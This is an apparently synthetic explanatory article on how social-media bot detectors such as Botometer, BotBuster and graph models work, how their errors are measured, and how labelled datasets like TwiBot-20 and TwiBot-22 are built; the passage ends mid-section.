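# Detecting social-media bots from account behaviour: how detectors are tested and why their accuracy differs between languages

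## What a bot detector decides and how its errors are counted

A social-media bot is an account where software does all or most of the posting, following, liking or replying. Some bots announce earthquakes or sports results. Others inflate follower counts, try to move the prices of stocks and cryptocurrencies, or join political arguments while posing as ordinary people. A bot detector is a program that estimates whether software runs an account, based on the account's profile, activity and posts. Platforms use detectors to find accounts to restrict, and researchers use them to find automated accounts to study or remove from their data. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first work on the problem to January 2010 and counts 236 detectors published since. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were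 bots.

### Automated, fake and harmful

Researchers have never agreed on how much automation makes an account a bot. Cresci attributes this partly to a split between computer scientists, who focus on the technology, and social scientists, who focus on its political and social effects. *Exploring social bots* (2024) adopts a definition under which a bot is an account "automated enough to produce content and/or interact with other accounts", but does not specify how much is enough. Ng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FATe of Bots*, include partially automated accounts. Matyjaszek (2026), in *Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level*, needed a rule that annotators could apply, and counted an account as a bot if any of its comments in the dataset showed signs of automation. An account with one scripted comment among many typed by hand is a bot under that rule but not under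 a definition that requires it to be "wholly or largely" automated, so the same account can be correctly labelled a bot in one dataset and human in another.

A social bot is a bot that presents itself as an ordinary person or takes part in conversation like one. Stieglitz and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, insist on this narrower sense, in which "social" refers to imitating a human, whether the bot is helpful or harmful. Grimme and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, use the term more broadly for many kinds of automatic agent, including ones that a person partly steers.

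Accounts that mix human and automated control are often called cyborgs, meaning bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots. They are not unusual, and *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) describes celebrities using bot-like tools to manage their fans.

Much of the confusion in public argument about bots comes from running together three properties that vary separately. Four ordinary cases pull them apart.

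| Account | Automated? | Fake? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-alert account | Yes | No | No |
| Purchased follower | Usually | Yes | Yes, it misleads people about popularity |
| Person who schedules posts | Partly | No | No |
| Paid human troll | No | Yes | Yes |

The purchased follower is the cheapest of these to produce, with Cresci reporting prices as low as $12 per thousand. Such an account need not post or reply to anyone, which also makes it easy to detect. In one set of experiments, 19 simple features were enough. A person who schedules posts writes them all and uses software only to publish them. That person is not a bot by the definition above, but a detector that uses posting times may flag the account because its posts are so regular.

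A troll is a person who types every word under an invented name, but developers sometimes train bot detectors on lists of exposed trolls. Matyjaszek points to a detector whose Reddit examples came entirely from the Russian troll accounts that Reddit disclosed in 2017, and notes that people often operate such accounts by hand. A detector trained on those examples may be good at recognising trolls, but its training included little that would help it recognise a weather bot.

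### What platforms permit

Platform rules roughly follow the same distinctions. Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, an account may automatically post content from an outside source, such as a news feed or weather data. It may send automated replies only to people who have signalled that they want them, and only one per interaction. The rules forbid automated likes and bulk following, and a bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's prior written approval. Developers must also switch on an "Automated" profile label, state in the bio who operates the account, and link it to an account that a human manages. Even an approved AI account may not impersonate a human, so a social bot that passes for a person breaks the rules even if its maker means well.

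X's executives have made its policy sound stricter than its written rules. According to Social Media Today, head of product Nikita Bier warned that accounts would probably face suspension if no human was "tapping on the screen", "even if you're just experimenting". Taken literally, his warning would apply to the weather account too. X's main concern seems to be AI-written spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) reports that X spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting live updates on its campaign against such spam.

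Other platforms also usually label permitted bots. Since March 31, 2026, Reddit has put an "App" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts, and it may ask an account that shows signs of automation to confirm that a person runs it, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* explains that Reddit is concerned with who operates an account and does not currently plan to act against AI-written posts that real people share, so an account can be full of machine-written text without being a bot. Mastodon users can tick a box reading "This is an automated account", which Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* treats as a courtesy. AT Protocol, the open standard Bluesky runs on, has a "bot" label that accounts can apply to themselves.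 TikTok lets people schedule posts with its own tool but prohibits bots that write fake comments or drive up likes, according to Ng and colleagues' 2025 comparison of platform policies.

Most platform rules against deception apply whether or not an account is automated. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy bans deceptive personas, paid engagement and multiple accounts that boost one another, but allows one person up to ten accounts for different purposes. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy concerns networks of inauthentic accounts under common control and the intent to deceive; automation is not part of the definition. The paid troll can therefore break both companies' rules with a bot score of zero, while the weather account can comply with X's rules with a score of one. A detector's output is evidence about who or what operates an account, but a moderator still has to decide whether the account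 has done anything wrong.

### Accounts, posts and groups

A detector can classify single posts, whole accounts or groups of accounts, and the choice affects how common bots appear to be. In Matyjaszek's Polish Reddit data, bots were 29% of the accounts (411 of 1,418) but wrote 58% of the comments, because the average bot wrote more than three times as many comments as the average human. Classifying individual comments suits someone who wants to remove bot comments from a large body of text but cannot look up every author.

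Group detectors search for coordinated behaviour across accounts. They can catch bots that would be missed individually, since coordinated accounts often look normal when examined one at a time. But Yang and colleagues note that not all coordinated accounts are automated, and Cresci warns that group detectors may misclassify highly coordinated humans as bots.

Account-level detection judges each account by its own profile, history and posts. Its weakness is that it assumes every bot differs visibly from a human when examined alone, which Cresci considers out of date for the more sophisticated bots. Still, platforms label, lock and suspend individual accounts, and most researchers have worked at this level, including those who have compared English with Spanish.

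### From labelled accounts to a verdict

Many account-level detectors learn from labelled examples, a method called supervised classification. The developers start with accounts that a person or procedure has labelled bot or human. They turn each account into a row of numbers, called features, such as the share of its posts that are reposts or the number of accounts it follows. They then split the accounts into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm finds which combinations of features in the training set tend to go with each label. The developers withhold the test set until the end, because a detector can score well on familiar accounts simply by having memorised them. The test counts a verdict as right if it matches the label, so a correct verdict on a wrongly labelled account counts as an error.

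The detector usually outputs a bot score between 0 and 1. Early versions of Botometer, a public tool that many studies have used, fed more than 1,000 features to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to an account's features and votes bot or human, and the score is the fraction of trees that vote bot. A score of 0.62 means that 62% of the trees voted bot. Yang and colleagues report that users very commonly misread such a score as meaning that 62% of accounts with that score are bots. Later versions of Botometer use a scale from zero to five instead.

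Classifying an account from its score requires a cut-off, above which the account counts as a bot. Ng and colleagues found that many academic systems use 0.5 or 0.7, and that researchers sometimes apply different cut-offs to the same detector for different purposes. An account that scores 0.62 can therefore be classified as a bot in one paper and as human in another.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a test set holds 100 bots and 100 humans, and a detector produces these (invented) results:

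| | Detector says bot | Detector says human |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bots | 90 caught | 10 missed |
| 100 humans | 20 wrongly flagged | 80 cleared |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all accounts | (90 + 80) ÷ 200 = 85% |
| Recall | bots caught ÷ all bots | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | humans flagged ÷ all humans | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
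| Precision | bots caught ÷ all accounts flagged | 90 ÷ 110 ≈ 82% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 2 × 0.82 × 0.90 ÷ (0.82 + 0.90) ≈ 0.86 |

The same 20 wrongly flagged people affect both the false positive rate and precision. The false positive rate is a human user's chance of being flagged, which is 20% here. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, which is what a moderator reviewing the 110 flagged accounts needs to know. It is 82% here and would change with the bot share, the proportion of bots among the accounts checked.

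F1 combines precision and recall into a score that is low if either is low. A detector with perfect precision that catches only one bot in ten gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.55. The formula does not include the 80 humans correctly labelled as human.

Another common measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that every bot scores higher than every human. AUC does not show how many humans the detector will flag at a particular cut-off.

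Accuracy counts a missed bot and a human wrongly flagged as a bot as one error each. On a test set of 100 bots and 100 humans, for example, one detector might catch 90 bots and wrongly flag 20 humans, while another catches 80 bots and wrongly flags 10 humans. Both would classify 170 of the 200 accounts correctly, an accuracy of 85%.

The same thing can happen between groups of users. Say that half of the bots and half of the humans in the first table post in English and the other half in Spanish, and that the 30 errors fall like this:

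| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Bots missed, of 50 | 9 | 1 |
| Humans flagged, of 50 | 6 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 28% |

The detector wrongly labels people who post in Spanish as bots more than twice as often as people who post in the other language, a difference that the two similar accuracy figures don't show.

Studies often compare groups by accuracy. Ng and colleagues ran BotBuster, a multilingual detector, on nine collections of labelled accounts and separated the users who wrote at least 80% of their tweets in English from those who wrote mainly in other languages. Average accuracy was 98.7% for the English group and 96.9% for the rest, so the detector misclassified 1.3 accounts per hundred in the first group and 3.1 in the second, more than twice as many. The size of the gap is a little uncertain because two of the nine rows in their results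 share the same non-English figures, apparently through a copying error. Without the suspect row, the gap shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1.3. The averages don't show whether the additional errors are people flagged as bots or bots the detector missed, and Ng and colleagues mention both possibilities. They recommend that researchers compare false positives and missed bots separately for each group of users.

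## Turning an account's activity into a bot score

Developers have come up with more than a thousand features for detecting bots. Most draw on one of six kinds of evidence: profile data, posting times, the mix of posts and reposts, repetition, wording, and links to other accounts. Wording depends most on language, and it causes most of the trouble when someone runs an English-trained detector on Spanish accounts.

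### The kinds of evidence

Profile data is the easiest to collect. It includes the account's age, the number of accounts it follows and is followed by, whether it still has the default picture, and how many digits are in its username. Bots made in bulk tend to be new, with few followers and incomplete profiles. The counts mean the same thing in every language, but interpreting the bio depends on the language it is written in. An operator can write a convincing bio in seconds but cannot change the account's creation date.

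A developer measures the time between an account's consecutive posts, then computes the average gap and how much the gaps vary. Software on a timer posts at nearly equal intervals and can post all night. A person using a scheduling tool can do the same, so timing alone is weak evidence that an account is a bot.

To measure an account's mix of activity, the developer divides its number of reposts, replies or posts with links by its total number of posts. Bots that amplify other people's messages mostly repost, and spam bots post a lot of links. Many people also mostly repost, so these shares are useful mainly in combination with other features.

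A detector can measure repetition by counting near-identical posts, calculating how varied the vocabulary is, or compressing the posts with a zip program, since repetitive text shrinks more. All three methods run on text in any language, but a normal value in English may not be normal in Spanish.

Wording features include the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and sentiment scores, which often come from lists of words rated for happiness or excitement. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) found that variation in how often an account used adjectives was the best single feature for recognising traditional spam bots, which post a lot of product promotion. Detectors can also count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, such as "ing". A program can count these in any language, but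 what it has learned about "ing" from English accounts will not help it much with Spanish ones.

Links to other accounts include whom an account follows, mentions and reposts, and what those accounts are like. Bots often promote one another, so an account that looks ordinary may be linked to suspicious ones. Collecting this evidence takes a long time, and *Social Bots* notes that many methods that use it cannot process large datasets.

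People who judge accounts by eye use some of the same evidence. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analysed feedback from Botometer users and found that those who called an account a bot cited its posting rate, its political content and its coordination with other accounts. Those who called an account human mostly said it was their own or they knew the owner. About 1.5% of the bot judgements mentioned scripted private messages, which detectors that rely on public data cannot use.

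### One account, six features

An invented account, used here as an example, posts about football in English. It is 300 days old, has posted 9,000 times, follows 1,500 accounts and has 100 followers. Of its latest 200 posts, 150 are reposts and 50 are its own, which contain 600 words in total.

Most of an account's features can each be calculated with one division, but the regularity of its posting times takes a slightly longer calculation. One way to measure it is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of observations in each category and the sum runs over all the categories. Entropy is low when nearly all observations fall into one category and high when they are spread evenly.

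Suppose a developer sorts the gaps before each of the 200 posts into eight categories, from "under a minute" to "over 12 hours". For this account, 175 gaps last between 30 and 60 minutes and 25 last between one and two hours. The shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the other six categories are empty and add nothing:

H = −(0.875 × log₂ 0.875 + 0.125 × log₂ 0.125) = 0.169 + 0.375 ≈ 0.54 bits

The maximum entropy for eight categories is 3 bits. A person whose 200 gaps fell into six of the categories, with counts of 50, 50, 25, 25, 25 and 25, would have an entropy of 2.5 bits.

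| Feature | Calculation | Value | If the account posted in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 9,000 ÷ 300 | 30 | Same |
| Accounts followed per follower | 1,500 ÷ 100 | 15 | Same |
| Share of reposts | 150 ÷ 200 | 75% | Same |
| Entropy of gaps | as above | 0.54 bits | Same |
| Different words ÷ all words | 150 ÷ 600 | 0.25 | Probably a little higher |
| Share of words on an English list of positive words | 48 ÷ 600 | 8% | Close to zero |

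The first four features do not depend on the language. The fifth can be computed in Spanish, but Spanish verbs and adjectives have more forms than English ones, so the same messages will usually contain more distinct words. The sixth no longer measures what its name suggests, and a Spanish account full of delighted posts about goals would look almost emotionless. Software built for English may also mistake the Spanish words "red" (net) and "once" (eleven), both common in football posts, for an English adjective and adverb.

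Whether these values point to a bot depends on the accounts used for comparison. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) analysed 2,432 Twitter accounts. Bots averaged 25.7 posts a day and humans 4.8. Bots followed an average of 14.6 accounts for each follower they had, and humans 1.5. The football account resembles the average bot on both measures, but individual accounts varied so much that neither number is enough to classify it, and a busy fan club could have the same values.

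### Botometer

Botometer combines hundreds of such weak clues. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, which opened to the public under that name in May 2014. To score a Twitter account, this version fetched the account's latest 200 tweets and recent tweets that mentioned the account, computed the features, and passed them to its random forest.

One tree in the forest might first test whether the football account follows more than ten accounts per follower, then whether its gap entropy is below 1 bit, and finally classify it as a bot. During training, the algorithm picks the tests that best separate the labelled bots from the humans. It builds each tree from a different random sample of accounts and considers a random selection of features when choosing each test, so the trees make different mistakes.

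A tree that tests for positive English words will still apply that test to a Spanish account. Because the account contains almost no such words, it will go down the same branch as English accounts with negative or neutral wording, so a meaningless value can change the vote. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) warn in *Botometer 101* that Botometer's language and sentiment features become meaningless for accounts that don't post in English.

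Version 3 of Botometer added training data and features but kept a single forest. Version 4, released in September 2020, replaced it with an "ensemble of specialised classifiers". Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues had noticed that human accounts resembled each other across datasets much more than bots did. A forest trained on spam bots learned clues that were little help in finding fake followers. The researchers therefore kept one general forest, trained on all the humans and bots, and added a separate forest for each type of bot, trained on bots of that type and an equal number of humans.

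The ensemble then uses a maximum rule, under which the forest with the largest number sets the account's score. Suppose the general forest gives the football account a bot score of 0.35, which counts as 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 in favour of human. The fake-follower forest gives it 0.80, the spammer forest 0.40, and the others less. The largest number is 0.80, so the account's score is 0.80 before a final adjustment, and its closest type is "fake follower". If the fake-follower forest had given it 0.60, the 0.65 for human would have been the largest number and the account's score would have been 0.35.

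The rule helps catch unfamiliar bots because a confident result from one specialised forest is enough to flag an account. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues compared versions 3 and 4 on six datasets that they had mostly kept out of training, although two shared some bots with the training data. Average recall doubled from 42% to 84%, and average precision rose from 52% to 64%. The rule also gives each human several chances to be mistaken for a bot, since any specialised forest can override the general one.

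Version 4 gives each account two overall scores, one based on all the features, including those that assume English, and one that leaves out everything related to language. CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the announcement from the Indiana University research centre behind the tool, explains that the website inferred an account's language from most of the tweets in a sample and showed the matching score. Researchers who used the API, the interface through which programs request data, had to choose which score to use.

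Neither choice is ideal for people who post in two languages. Under the majority rule, someone who tweets 60% in English and 40% in Spanish gets the English score, even though the wording features are meaningless for the Spanish tweets. An earlier version of Botometer tended to classify people who posted in several languages as bots, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020).

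The language-independent score excludes meaningless features but also some useful ones. In Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues' analysis, the most informative feature for traditional spam bots involved adjectives, and the most informative for political "social spambots" involved sentiment. For fake followers, it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers. Switching to the language-independent score should therefore reduce the detector's accuracy least for fake followers, because their most informative feature does not involve words.

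### Profile-only and language-agnostic models

BotometerLite, released alongside version 4, used only profile data so that it could check accounts faster. Twitter's limits allowed version 4 to check at most 43,200 accounts a day, while BotometerLite could check about 8.6 million. Twitter also attached a copy of the author's profile to every tweet, so researchers could score accounts in old collections using their profiles from the time of each tweet.

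The developers also used less training data. Because some of the labelled datasets contradicted each other, the developers tried every combination of the eight datasets and kept the five that gave the best results overall. Yang and colleagues still recommended version 4 where possible, because BotometerLite may be less accurate on some types of bot.

Language-agnostic detectors can use more than profiles. Knauth (2019), in *Language-Agnostic Twitter-Bot Detection*, combined language-independent features of accounts, tweets and behaviour, and reached an accuracy of 98.8% on 8,385 accounts. This is strong evidence that a detector can identify bots without analysing wording when the accounts are similar to those it was trained on. The result may not carry over to another language, because Spanish-speaking users, for example, may post at different times or repost more often, even though the features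 are calculated in the same way.

Cresci argues that detectors relying on a single kind of evidence are easier to evade. This is a drawback of profile-only models, because a bot operator who knows which few numbers they use has less to imitate.

### Activity as a string of letters

"Digital DNA" records the order of an account's actions, which averages and percentages leave out. Katyal traces this approach to Cresci's group. The detector writes one letter for each action, such as A for an original post, C for a reply and T for a repost. An account that repeatedly makes three reposts and then an original post is recorded as TTTATTTATTTA.

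The original version of the method looks for the longest stretch shared by the strings of all accounts in a group. Accounts that run the same script may share very long stretches, while the stretch shared by unrelated people soon gets shorter as more of them are added. To assess a single account, developers instead compress its string and measure how much it shrinks.

The letters do not show what language the posts are in. They also omit much other information, so an account that reposts earthquake alerts and one that reposts scams could have the same string.

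### Mixtures of experts, graphs and language models

BotBuster, the multilingual detector that Ng and colleagues tested on accounts in English and other languages, has separate models, called experts, for parts of an account such as the username, bio, profile numbers and posts. Each expert estimates how likely the account is to be a bot, and the detector combines their estimates into a single probability. If some data is missing, the remaining experts can still produce a score, for example when an account has a username but no saved posts. Botometer's version 4 instead has a specialist model for each type of bot. BotMoE, a later detector, uses experts for profile data, text and network connections.

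Graph models make more use of connections. They represent each account as a point and each relationship, such as following, as a line between two points. BotRGCN, a widely used example, starts with a row of numbers for each account. It then updates each row by mixing in the rows of connected accounts, with separate learned weights for each type of relationship. After one update, a row reflects the account's immediate neighbours, and after two it also reflects the neighbours' neighbours. A final step uses the row to classify the account as a bot or a human.

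A graph model can expose a bot with an unremarkable profile if obvious bots surround it. It can also raise the bot score of a person whom many bots happen to follow. A graph model can work without posts, but many, including some versions of BotRGCN, add text to each account's row and so still depend on language.

Some detectors use a language model to convert an account's posts into a row of numbers, which a smaller classifier uses to label the account. Others give a large language model the profile, posts and connections separately and combine its judgements. LMBot trains a language model to reproduce what a graph model has learned, so that the language model can classify accounts without the graph. How well these detectors handle Spanish depends on how much Spanish the language model learned and which accounts the developers used for training.

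### Bots that write with language models

Older bots could often be detected because they reused templates with a narrow vocabulary. An operator can now have a language model write every post differently, in fluent English or Spanish. Developers therefore need to know how well a detector can still identify bots from data other than the text.

Katyal tested this on the collection mentioned above, which had 1,387 accounts labelled human and 1,045 labelled bot. One random forest used 24 account-history features, including daily posting and follower rates, follow ratios and the structure of usernames. Another used 12 content features, such as the length of the bio and the number of hashtags in one sampled post. A third used both sets. In five-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each fifth of the accounts after training it on the other four-fifths, the AUC was 0.977 for account history,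 0.830 for content and 0.981 for both.

On a separate test set of 730 accounts, the account-history model wrongly flagged 14 of 416 humans (3.4%) and missed 37 of 314 bots. The content model wrongly flagged 54 humans and missed 101 bots.

Katyal then imitated the effect of a language model by editing the bots' posts, for example by removing surplus links and hashtags and toning down capital letters. The content model's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal replaced the bots' content features with values typical of humans, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance. The account-history model's AUC necessarily stayed at 0.981 in both tests because none of its features came from the text of the posts.

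The results are less informative about present-day bots than the paper's title suggests. The accounts date from 2017–18, before capable language models, and no language model was used in the rewriting. The content model used only a bio and a single post, so it was a much weaker comparison than a detector that analyses 200 posts. The humans were also unusually easy to recognise because 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. Paid verification has since made that badge less useful as evidence. The study does show that account history alone can separate bots from humans very well in one old English-language collection. Katyal acknowledges that it would work less well against operators who acquire established accounts or let new ones age.

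*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used accounts whose posts came from language models. Its detector has two channels. The first uses GPT-2, an early language model, to convert the profile text into a row of numbers. The second takes counts from the profile, the results of two programs that estimate whether AI wrote each tweet, and a compressed string of the account's posts, reposts and replies. A small neural network combines the two channels and labels the account.

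Wang and colleagues tested their detector on two English-language datasets. Fox8-23 contains 1,140 bots found on Twitter and 1,140 human accounts from older collections, and BotSim-24 comes from a simulated social network in which language models run the bots. They randomly assigned 60% of the accounts to training, 20% to tuning and 20% to testing. They also tried existing detectors on the same data.

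| Detector | Main evidence | Accuracy, Fox8-23 | Accuracy, BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA with compression | Order of actions | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and network | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| BotRGCN, best of three versions | Graph | 97.4% | 69.2% |
| CACL, a newer graph model | Graph | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| LMBot | Language model taught by a graph model | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, activity and AI-text estimates | 98.5% | 97.5% |
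| TRACE-Bot with profile data alone | Profile | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The profile-only version in the last row, which omits the activity strings and AI-text estimates, did as well as the full model on Fox8-23 and was more accurate on BotSim-24. This weakens Wang and colleagues' explanation that TRACE-Bot performs well because it combines several kinds of evidence. The reported percentages imply that the two versions each made seven errors on 456 Fox8-23 accounts. On BotSim-24, the percentages are consistent with a test set of 200 bots and 200 humans, in which the full model wrongly flagged nine humans and the profile-only version wrongly flagged two.

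Tweets alone gave an accuracy of 82.2% on Fox8-23 and 79.5% on BotSim-24. Activity strings alone gave 88.2% on Fox8-23 but 55.0% on BotSim-24, barely better than chance. Both this study and Katyal's therefore suggest that profiles are the stronger evidence. However, TRACE-Bot counts the name and bio as part of the profile, so even its profile-only version uses written language.

Profiles may also have worked well on Fox8-23 partly because the detector learned to tell older collections from newer ones. The human accounts came from collections made years before the bots were collected, and the profile data included each account's creation date. BotSim-24's accounts are simulated, so success on them may not carry over to real accounts.

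Using estimates of whether text is AI-written to detect bots poses a particular risk to people writing in a second language. Someone who drafts a post in Spanish and asks a chatbot to translate it will publish machine-written English, even though their account isn't automated. A detector could flag that person as a bot, and neither dataset was designed to measure how often this would happen.

### Which tools still work

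Every version of Botometer depended on data from Twitter, so small changes to Twitter's API could make some of the detector's features unusable. For example, when Twitter stopped providing time-zone and language information, Botometer's feature count fell from 1,209 to 1,160. The end of free API access in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover, was much more serious because it cut off Botometer's supply of current tweets.

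The public tool, now called Botometer X, is an archive. Users can look up scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Accounts created since then have no score, and an account that has changed owners keeps its old one. The scores come from BotometerLite, so researchers can no longer use the tool to compare an account's English score with its language-independent score. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* catalogue entry also lists new scores for data that users supply, but the package documentation describes only the archived ones.

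Supplying that data has become expensive. X has charged for its API by use since early 2026, at $0.005 per post read, according to Archivarix's *X API v2 (official)*. At that price, the 200 tweets that Botometer's version 4 needed would cost $1 per account, or $10,000 for a study of 10,000 accounts, not counting tweets that mention those accounts.

Researchers can still run many detectors on account data they already have. Katyal has published code, as have Wang and colleagues, and Ng and colleagues' 2026 comparison used BotBuster on existing labelled accounts. Some developers have also built detectors for platforms other than X. *Bots into the Fediverse* describes a detector for Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky that combines profile data with numerical representations of text, and reports that it sorts accounts into four classes with 97.4% accuracy.

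## Collecting and labelling the accounts

Researchers outside the platforms can rarely find out who or what runs an account, so they have to label it bot or human from indirect evidence, such as an annotator's opinion or the fact that someone sold it as a follower. Each kind of evidence covers only some accounts, which affects what a detector learns and how hard its test is.

### Six sources of labels

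Human annotators read an account's profile and posts and decide whether it is a bot. For *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, four undergraduates spent a month labelling accounts this way. All four agreed on 96% of the most popular accounts but on only 81% in one of the less popular groups. Annotators can spot obvious spam but tend to miss bots that imitate people well. Even when they agree, they can be wrong, because they may share a mistaken idea of how bots behave. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people are more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

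Differing definitions of a bot also cause errors. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, point out that annotators may label a cyborg (a partly automated account) as human because it can reply to messages, which inflates the false positive rate of a detector meant to flag any such account.

Researchers run trap accounts, or honeypots, to attract bots. The caverlee-2011 dataset contains 22,223 "content polluters" caught this way between December 2009 and August 2010. Traps find bots that approach strangers, mainly spammers, but miss bots that only repost one politician or follow paying customers. People sometimes contact traps too, so contact alone does not prove that an account is a bot.

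Buying followers gives researchers accounts that they know came from a seller. Ng and colleagues point out that this method finds only the kinds of bot that sellers offer. It misses, for example, bots that a political group has built for its own use. Some accounts may also be wrongly labelled as bots, since a seller could deliver hacked accounts or people paid to follow.

Self-declared bots are the easiest to label correctly, although a label can become wrong if the owner later starts posting by hand. The botwiki-2019 dataset lists about 700 self-declared bots, including accounts that post computer-generated art or announce world holidays. It contains no bots whose owners hide that the accounts are automated.

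Suspended accounts are easy to label because the platform has already judged them. But platforms suspend people for harassment as well as bots for spam, and they miss many bots. Ng and colleagues warn that such labels may be biased against particular languages or regions. If a platform wrongly suspended Spanish speakers more often than others, a detector trained on its decisions would learn to mislabel them as bots more often, and a test with similar labels would count those errors as correct.

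Some datasets use verified accounts as their human examples. The celebrity-2019 dataset, for example, consists of verified celebrities. A verified account can still be automated, so a verified news outlet whose software posts every headline can be labelled "human". Celebrities also have far more followers than most people, so training a detector on them provides little information about ordinary users. Cresci and colleagues raise a similar objection to a critic who tested a detector on public figures, noting that social media teams typically manage such accounts.

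### TwiBot-20 and disputed accounts

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) built *TwiBot-20* to cover a wider range of accounts. In July 2020 they started from 40 accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, including Nancy Pelosi's and Amazon's. They then traced follower and following links up to three steps out. This gave them 229,573 accounts, of which they labelled 11,826.

Five paid crowdworkers judged each account, using a guide to signs of a bot such as unoriginal tweets, repeated tweets and irrelevant links. Feng and colleagues used answers only from workers who got more than 80% of a set of clear-cut cases right. They then assigned the labels in four steps:

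1. They labelled every verified account human.
2. They labelled any other account bot or human if at least four of the five workers agreed.
3. If the vote was closer, they sent the account simple questions by direct message and judged any answers.
4. The research team examined the remaining accounts and discarded those on which it could not agree.

Discarding disputed accounts makes a test easier, because accounts that people find hard to judge are often hard for a detector too. Suppose a test has 100 accounts, and at least four of five annotators agree on 80 of them. A detector gets 76 of those 80 right but only 12 of the 20 disputed ones, so its accuracy is 88%. If the researchers drop the disputed accounts, the detector's accuracy rises to 95%, although the detector itself hasn't changed. On a real platform, it would still have to judge accounts like those 20.

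The third and fourth steps reduced this problem in TwiBot-20 by keeping some of the disputed accounts. The workers made 63,816 judgements, enough to judge about 12,760 accounts five times each. The dataset has 11,826 labelled accounts. If the missing accounts were all dropped because of disputes, the researchers discarded about 7% of the accounts judged. A detector that scored 85% on the labelled accounts and 50% on the discarded ones would have scored about 82% on all of them.

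The discarded accounts may not have been spread evenly across languages. Workers need to understand a post to judge whether it is original or whether its link is irrelevant, but Feng and colleagues do not list language skills among their requirements for workers. Workers may therefore have disagreed more often about accounts whose posts they could not read.

Existing detectors did much worse on TwiBot-20 than on the older cresci-2017 dataset. A random forest that used profile data, trained separately on each dataset, scored 98.5% on cresci-2017 and 81.9% on TwiBot-20. Botometer's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 55.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute this to bots having evolved, but a difference in the definition of a bot may have contributed. Feng and colleagues set out to find malicious bots, whereas Botometer was also built to recognise harmless, self-declared ones.

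### TwiBot-22 and labels from software

For *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected a million accounts, starting from the account of NeurIPS, an AI conference. At each step they sampled accounts with varied profile data, such as high, medium and low follower counts. They could not label them all by hand, so they asked experts to label 1,000, with five judging each account.

They trained seven detectors on 800 of these accounts, used the detectors to label the whole collection, and discarded the least certain 40% of each detector's predictions. Eight hand-written rules, based on clues such as spam keywords and verified status, provided further labels. The researchers combined the remaining predictions with the rules' labels using a program called Snorkel, then trained a small neural network on the result. The network produced the final labels, classifying 860,057 accounts as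 human and 139,943 as bots.

The final labels matched the experts' labels on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for checking. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. At 90.5%, about 95,000 of the million labels would be wrong, which is a large number given that only 140,000 accounts are labelled as bots.

TwiBot-20's "80% accuracy standard" appears to be the pass mark for individual crowdworkers on clear-cut cases, not a measure of how accurate the finished labels are. Feng and colleagues nevertheless compare the 90.5% with it, and *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) describes TwiBot-22's labels as 10.5% more accurate. Better evidence comes from a separate study in which experts judged accounts from both datasets and agreed more often with TwiBot-22's labels.

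Labels produced by software can also favour detectors that resemble that software. Three of the seven detectors used to label TwiBot-22 were graph models (GAT, GCN and R-GCN). When Feng and colleagues compared 35 detectors on TwiBot-22, the three most accurate were BotRGCN, GAT and GCN. On TwiBot-20, which people had labelled, the same three ranked fifth, eighth and thirteenth. They may therefore have done well on TwiBot-22 partly because similar models helped label it.

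### Simple rules that nearly match published detectors

According to Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, Hays and colleagues originally wanted to separate bots from people for research on harmful information, not to study bot datasets. They ran an off-the-shelf model on a public dataset, immediately got 99% accuracy, and assumed they had made a mistake.

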